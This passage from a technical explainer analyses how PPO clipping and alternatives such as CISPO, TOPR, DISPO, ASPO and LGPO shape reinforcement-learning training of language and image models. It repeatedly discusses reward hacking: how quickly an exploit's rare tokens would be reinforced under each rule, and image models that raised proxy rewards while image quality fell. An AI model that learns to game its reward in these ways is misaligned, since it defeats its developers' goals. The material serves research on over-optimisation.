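| Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |

In the last row, a token from a bad response has become three times as likely since sampling. PPO gives it a weight of 3, and would give it 300 if the ratio were 300. So PPO clipping, unlike a cap, leaves some weights without an upper limit.

None of these rules depends on the size of the reward. Tokens with advantages of 0.1 and 10 reach the limit at the same ratio, although the token with the larger advantage may reach it in fewer steps. The rules also have no effect until an update moves the ratios away from 1, whereas a cap on exp(r/β) applies from the first step.

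PPO clipping limits how much a token's probability can grow per batch, but it doesn't cap the total growth. Suppose an exploit depends on one token with probability 0.001, and each batch raises that probability by the full 20 per cent allowed. The ratio resets to 1 at the start of each batch, so the growth compounds, and the token's probability passes 50 per cent after 35 batches. If the exploit needs three such tokens, its probability can grow by 73 per cent per batch. A fixed reward ceiling r_C, by contrast, stays the same across batches. Clipping doesn't strictly enforce the per-batch limit either, because one large step can overshoot it and updates on other samples can push the ratio further.

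Truncated importance sampling can also correct for the mismatch between the serving program that generates responses and the training program that computes gradients. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct weights in both kinds of program before any training. The ratio between the two programs' probabilities differed from 1 by more than 0.05 for 11.5 per cent of sampled tokens. If a system uses the serving program's probabilities in the PPO ratio, a mismatch of that size takes up more than a quarter of a clipping range of 0.2. The correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, and caps that ratio so that rare large mismatches don't dominate.

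### Why upper clipping favours likely tokens

With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, a gain of only 0.002, while a token with probability 0.60 reaches it at 0.72, a gain of 0.12. A token that starts above about 0.83 can't reach the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1.

The rule lets both tokens' probabilities grow by the same proportion, but the rare token reaches its limit sooner. If each token has its own adjustable score, raising the score slightly increases log π at a rate of 1 − π, which is 0.99 for the rare token and 0.40 for the likely one. The same small increase in score therefore moves the rare token's ratio about 2.5 times as fast.

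The MiniMax team saw this effect while training its model to reason at length. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in a solution, had low probabilities in the base model. Their ratios rose quickly, so clipping removed them after the first of the 16 rounds of updates on each batch. DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper limit, did not help enough. On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition in half as many training steps.

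MiniMax kept CISPO for its next models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links CISPO's origin to large mixture-of-experts models, whose token ratios are numerically unstable.

These words matter because they lead to better solutions. But the same clipping would also slow the reinforcement of an exploit's first token if that token were equally rare, so replacing PPO clipping with CISPO removes an obstacle to reinforcing both.

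### The dispute over random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen-Math models improved markedly on the MATH-500 test after training with random rewards. Several other model families showed no comparable gain. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in the training algorithm and proposed that it was upper clipping. If clipping favours responses that are already likely, and a model's likely responses are mostly correct, training with random rewards could raise its accuracy.

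Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, describe two rival explanations for the gains from random rewards. One is contamination, meaning that Qwen-Math may have seen the test problems before, so training only strengthened memorised answers. Oertell and colleagues instead attribute the gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. In their experiments, random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

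Chen and colleagues argue that clipping does not directly cause the gains from random rewards. They derive an upper bound on how much upper clipping changes the training objective under random rewards, and conclude that this change provides no meaningful learning signal. The bound contains the reciprocal of the smallest token probability, which can be very large in a language model, so the bound is probably loose. Their experiments are more persuasive because they also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math models cannot explain.

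They do find that clipping lowered the policy's entropy, which is the average of −log π and measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. This made the models' outputs more predictable, but lower entropy alone did not guarantee higher accuracy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that entropy fell consistently under random rewards in many model families, and they regard the reported improvements as a predictable result of that fall.

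Both groups agree that clipping can change a policy even when the rewards are meaningless, but they disagree about whether that change explains the higher scores. Becoming more predictable should help a model only if its most likely answer is usually right. That would fit the mixed results, though it leaves open how much of any one model's gain comes from contamination.

### How the two limits move entropy

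Park and colleagues separate the effects of the upper and lower limits. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token are equally common and cancel on average. When a token's ratio is above the upper limit, clipping removes the upward pushes and keeps the downward ones, and it does the reverse when the ratio is below the lower limit.

The effect on entropy depends on which tokens are beyond the limits. In one of the two simplified training rules that Park and colleagues analyse, the change in entropy is proportional to

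p_low · (S_low − H) − p_high · (S_high − H)

Here p_low and p_high are the probabilities that a token drawn from the current policy is beyond the lower and upper limits. S_low and S_high are the average values of −log π for those tokens, and H is the entropy. If the tokens beyond the limits are rarer than average, both brackets are positive, so lower clipping raises entropy and upper clipping reduces it.

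Trained language models usually meet this condition, because a few tokens hold most of the probability. Suppose one token has probability 0.90 and ten others have 0.01 each. For each rare token, −log π is 4.6, well above the entropy of about 0.56. The common token can never reach the upper limit on the ratio, so clipping there affects only the rare ones. It removes updates that would raise their probability, so they lose probability on balance and the policy becomes more predictable.

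The result does not hold for every possible policy, and the proof assumes that each token's score can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a real network. Park and colleagues also tested the result in training on mathematics problems with genuine rewards. By adjusting the two clipping limits, they could control entropy, prevent it from collapsing and improve the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

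When entropy is low, the model seldom samples unusual responses, so it has few chances to learn from them, whether they are excellent solutions or exploits. Tightening the lower clipping limit or raising the upper one should keep more of both in the samples.

### Treating successes and failures differently

PPO clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, but it uses the ratio as the weight in both cases. Three methods change this.

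TOPR, the algorithm in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, gives every successful response a weight of 1 and every failed one a weight of min(ρ, 1), where ρ is now the ratio for the whole response. Le Roux and colleagues don't weight successes by the ratio because it is near 0 for a good answer that the model has almost stopped giving, which would make recovery very slow. They let a failure's weight shrink to 0 because otherwise training keeps pushing its probability down without limit and eventually damages the model.

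One experiment trained Llama 3 8B on 16 sampled solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without drawing new samples during training. PPO made little progress because most responses soon left its clipping range. Plain REINFORCE, with no ratio and no clipping, improved at first and then collapsed. TOPR kept improving and did substantially better than training on the correct solutions alone.

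Capping the ratio at 1 for successes as well gave similar results, with a slightly higher peak accuracy, when successes had a large influence on training. It did worse when successes had little influence, which is where TOPR's constant weight should help most.

Removing the cap did no apparent harm at first, because the software also limited the total size of each gradient. When Le Roux and colleagues relaxed that limit and used data with 60 per cent failures, the model trained without the cap produced bad reasoning in 31 per cent of its solutions, compared with 12 per cent before training. TOPR still improved on the starting model under the same conditions.

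TOPR gives every success a weight of 1, including exploits that pass the checker. Training on old samples therefore keeps reinforcing an exploit even after the model has almost stopped producing it. A weight of min(ρ, 1) would shrink as the exploit became less likely.

In *DISPO*, Karaman, Rawal and colleagues (2026) set four limits on the token ratio, one for each combination of success or failure and ratio above or below 1. They tested each limit on Qwen3-14B-Base. For successes, they started by training on correct responses at a constant weight of 1, then let the ratio vary in one direction. For failures, they started with the full method, then fixed the weight at 1 in one direction.

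| Response | Ratio | Change tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Above 1 | Allow weights above 1 | Faster learning and rising entropy, then a gradual decline |
| Correct | Below 1 | Allow weights below 1 | Modest gains and falling entropy |
| Incorrect | Above 1 | Hold the weight at 1 | Sudden collapse into repetition |
| Incorrect | Below 1 | Hold the weight at 1 | Sudden collapse, with responses shrinking towards zero length |

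For correct responses with rising ratios, performance peaked higher and improved for longer with a limit of 1.28 than with a limit of 11. A tight limit was harmful for incorrect responses, because it stopped the model from unlearning mistakes that had become more likely.

The final method, DISPO, lets the weight vary between 0.8 and 11 for a correct token and between 0 and 101 for an incorrect one. The table shows accuracy averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

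| Model and test | DAPO | CISPO | DISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 50.2% | 55.4% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 91.9% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2024 | 45.8% | 48.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 43.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Minerva | 44.9% | 43.5% | 44.6% |

MiniMax had not published CISPO's clipping limits, so Karaman and colleagues chose an upper limit of 101, which they say effectively turns clipping off. Their version of CISPO collapsed with tighter limits. CISPO's lead over DAPO in this table is therefore evidence for keeping the gradients of all tokens, but not for any particular cap. Karaman and colleagues suspect that DISPO's accuracy would decline in longer runs, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

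Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* that the ratio gives the largest weights to the wrong tokens in correct responses. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the ratio alone determines which tokens get the largest updates. If the probability of a token in a correct response has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, its weight is only 1/9, although this is the token whose probability most needs to rise. Their method, ASPO, inverts the ratio for correct responses, which turns 1/9 into 9. The inverted ratio, 1/ρ, grows without bound as a token's probability falls, so ASPO limits extreme weights while keeping their gradients.

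Wang, Liu and colleagues report that ASPO trained more stably than GRPO-based methods and performed better on mathematics and programming. They say the ordinary ratio makes already likely tokens even more likely, which lowers entropy. That seems to contradict DISPO's finding that allowing weights above 1 on successes raised entropy.

Part of the conflict comes from what each group holds fixed. Among tokens with the same old probability, the token that is now most likely has the highest ratio, as Wang, Liu and colleagues say. But across all tokens, only those that were once rare can have very high ratios. A token that started at a probability of 0.9 can never have a ratio above about 1.11, while one that started at 0.01 can reach a ratio of 3 with a probability of only 0.03. Allowing large ratios, as Karaman and colleagues did, therefore mostly strengthens tokens that started out rare. Karaman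 and colleagues also trained differently, leaving out failures in their tests on successes.

### Whether training needs the ratio

GRPO multiplies the gradient by the policy ratio to correct for samples from an older policy, and also uses the ratio to determine when clipping takes effect. Several groups have removed one of these uses and kept the other.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary GRPO and with a version that fixed the policy ratio at 1. The two reached comparable accuracy, but the fixed-ratio version learned more smoothly, with less repetition and a slower fall in entropy. The average ratio per response in ordinary GRPO was only about 1.0004, so it had a tiny effect on any one update, though the researchers argue that these effects accumulate.

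In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They varied the age of the samples by changing how often the sampling model received new parameters. With ε = 0.2, training with and without the multiplier gave nearly identical results, while training with no clipping collapsed. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3 sped up learning without making training less stable, except when all samples came from the original model.

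Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle task, with two updates per batch. Removing the multiplier from GRPO had little effect over 300 steps, but removing clipping made training seriously unstable. They also found the multiplier unnecessary in DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, which uses one ratio per response.

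Dr. GRPO was also stable without clipping for 300 steps. Zhang, Kim and colleagues attribute this to its updates, which are smaller because it does not divide advantages by the standard deviation. The need for clipping may therefore depend partly on how large the advantages are.

Clipping has no effect when each batch gets only one update, because every policy ratio is then exactly 1. Resampling this often makes the data fresher, but it also removes the only restraint on the updates. In this setting, GRPO improved at first and then collapsed within 800 steps.

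Their alternative, LGPO, needs no ratio. It skips any response whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. The reasoning is that changing an outcome's probability p by a small amount δ creates a KL divergence of at least about

δ² / (2p(1 − p))

which is largest when p is close to 0 or 1. LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch. On four mathematics tests it averaged 26.0 per cent, against 25.5 for GRPO, with one model and 34.0 against 33.0 with another, and it cut training time by about 18 per cent. A rule of this kind rarely skips an unusual response, so it would do little to slow a rare exploit until the model had become confident in it.

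Methods other than clipping can also stabilise training without the multiplier. *ASymPO* (2026) studied asynchronous training, in which the samples come from older versions of the model. A method with neither a ratio nor clipping collapsed in all three model families tested, but two methods that rebalanced the updates from good and bad responses stayed stable without using the old probabilities.

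These results revise an older explanation of why PPO uses clipping. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), Saurabh Garg and colleagues found that, in simulated robots, PPO's gradients had heavy tails, which grew heavier as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. They traced the tails mainly to the ratios and advantages, and concluded that PPO's clipping rules served mostly to control the tails. A robust method of averaging the gradients could replace those rules without hurting performance.

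In the language-model experiments, removing the multiplier stops large ratios from causing extreme gradients, but training without clipping still often collapses. Clipping must therefore do more than control heavy tails in the ratio. It also prevents training from repeatedly pushing the same response in the same direction.

The policy ratio can still matter when the samples are old. Yao and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. The sampling policy chooses them 30, 60 and 10 per cent of the time, so the average reward is 0.58. Multiplying each action's frequency by its advantage gives weights of −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. The second-best action gets about three times the weight of the best one because it is sampled six times as often. If training keeps using these samples without the ratio, the policy converges to the second-best action. Training can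 likewise reinforce a common good response more than a rare excellent one, and clipping would not reverse that order.

### When clipping stopped restraining image models

The closest evidence linking faulty clipping to over-optimisation comes from image generators, which start with random noise and remove it in steps. To make GRPO possible, the methods Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO add randomness at each step, so the model draws the next version of the image from a Gaussian distribution. The policy ratio compares the probability of that draw before and after an update.

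*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that these ratios drifted below 1. If an update moves the centre of the Gaussian by d standard deviations of the added noise, the log ratio has an average of −d²/2 and a standard deviation of d. About 48 per cent of ratios are above 1 when d is 0.1, but only about 2 per cent are when d is 4. With so few ratios above 1, upper clipping almost never takes effect, so favoured images keep their full influence however far the model has moved.

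For any kind of model, the average log ratio over samples from the old policy is minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive. Language models therefore have this drift too, although the paper presents it as a difference from them. The difference must be the size of the drift compared with the spread of the ratios. The ratios stayed within about 0.001 of 1, which suggests that the software averages log-probabilities over an image's many dimensions. Averaging shrinks the drift and the spread by the same factor.

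During Flow-GRPO training, no policy ratio exceeded the upper clipping limit at any step. Ratios often fell below the lower limit, but only at the last step of image generation. Clipping therefore restrained some of the updates away from bad images but none towards rewarded ones.

GRPO-Guard corrects this by adding d²/2 back to each log ratio, which centres the ratios on 1, and then rescaling them so that one clipping range suits every step. It also evens out the size of the gradients, which had varied by a factor of about 20 between steps. After the correction, roughly equal shares of the ratios crossed the upper and lower clipping limits.

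Wang, Liang and colleagues trained two image models on three proxy rewards. GenEval measures whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and positions. The text reward measures whether the image shows the requested words, and PickScore predicts human preferences. The quality score averages three other models' ratings and is scaled so that the untrained model scores 1.

| Model and proxy reward | Proxy before training | Proxy, ordinary clipping | Quality, ordinary clipping | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
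|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, text | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 1.16 | 23.3 | 1.20 |
| Flux.1-dev, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Flux.1-dev, text | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.02 |

In four of the five comparisons, ordinary clipping raised the proxy reward while image quality fell below its starting level. With the text reward, for instance, lettering spread until little else remained in the picture. GRPO-Guard reached almost the same proxy rewards with better quality every time, so the better quality did not come from learning less. Human judges also preferred its images on the GenEval and text tasks.

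The table cannot show how much of the improvement came from clipping, because the GRPO-Guard runs for SD3.5-M also had evened-out gradients and used a third of the ordinary runs' learning rate. An ablation on the text task separates the stages. Centring the ratios alone greatly reduced the loss of quality, and rescaling them reduced it further while slightly slowing the rise in the proxy reward. This is better evidence that clipping matters, although centring also removes a term from the gradient, so it changes more than which samples are clipped.

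The experiment concerns how fast the model learns from favoured images, and it never limits the reward. The same clipping range applies whether an image's advantage is slightly positive or extreme. The experiment therefore supports the view that a working limit on policy change can reduce over-optimisation, but it does not test whether capping the highest rewards would do the same.

Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping cannot repair a flawed reward model. The PickScore runs also show a weakness in the quality score. Flow-GRPO's score rose to 1.16 on that task, yet its images had nearly identical faces across different random starting points, and the people in them had distorted bodies.
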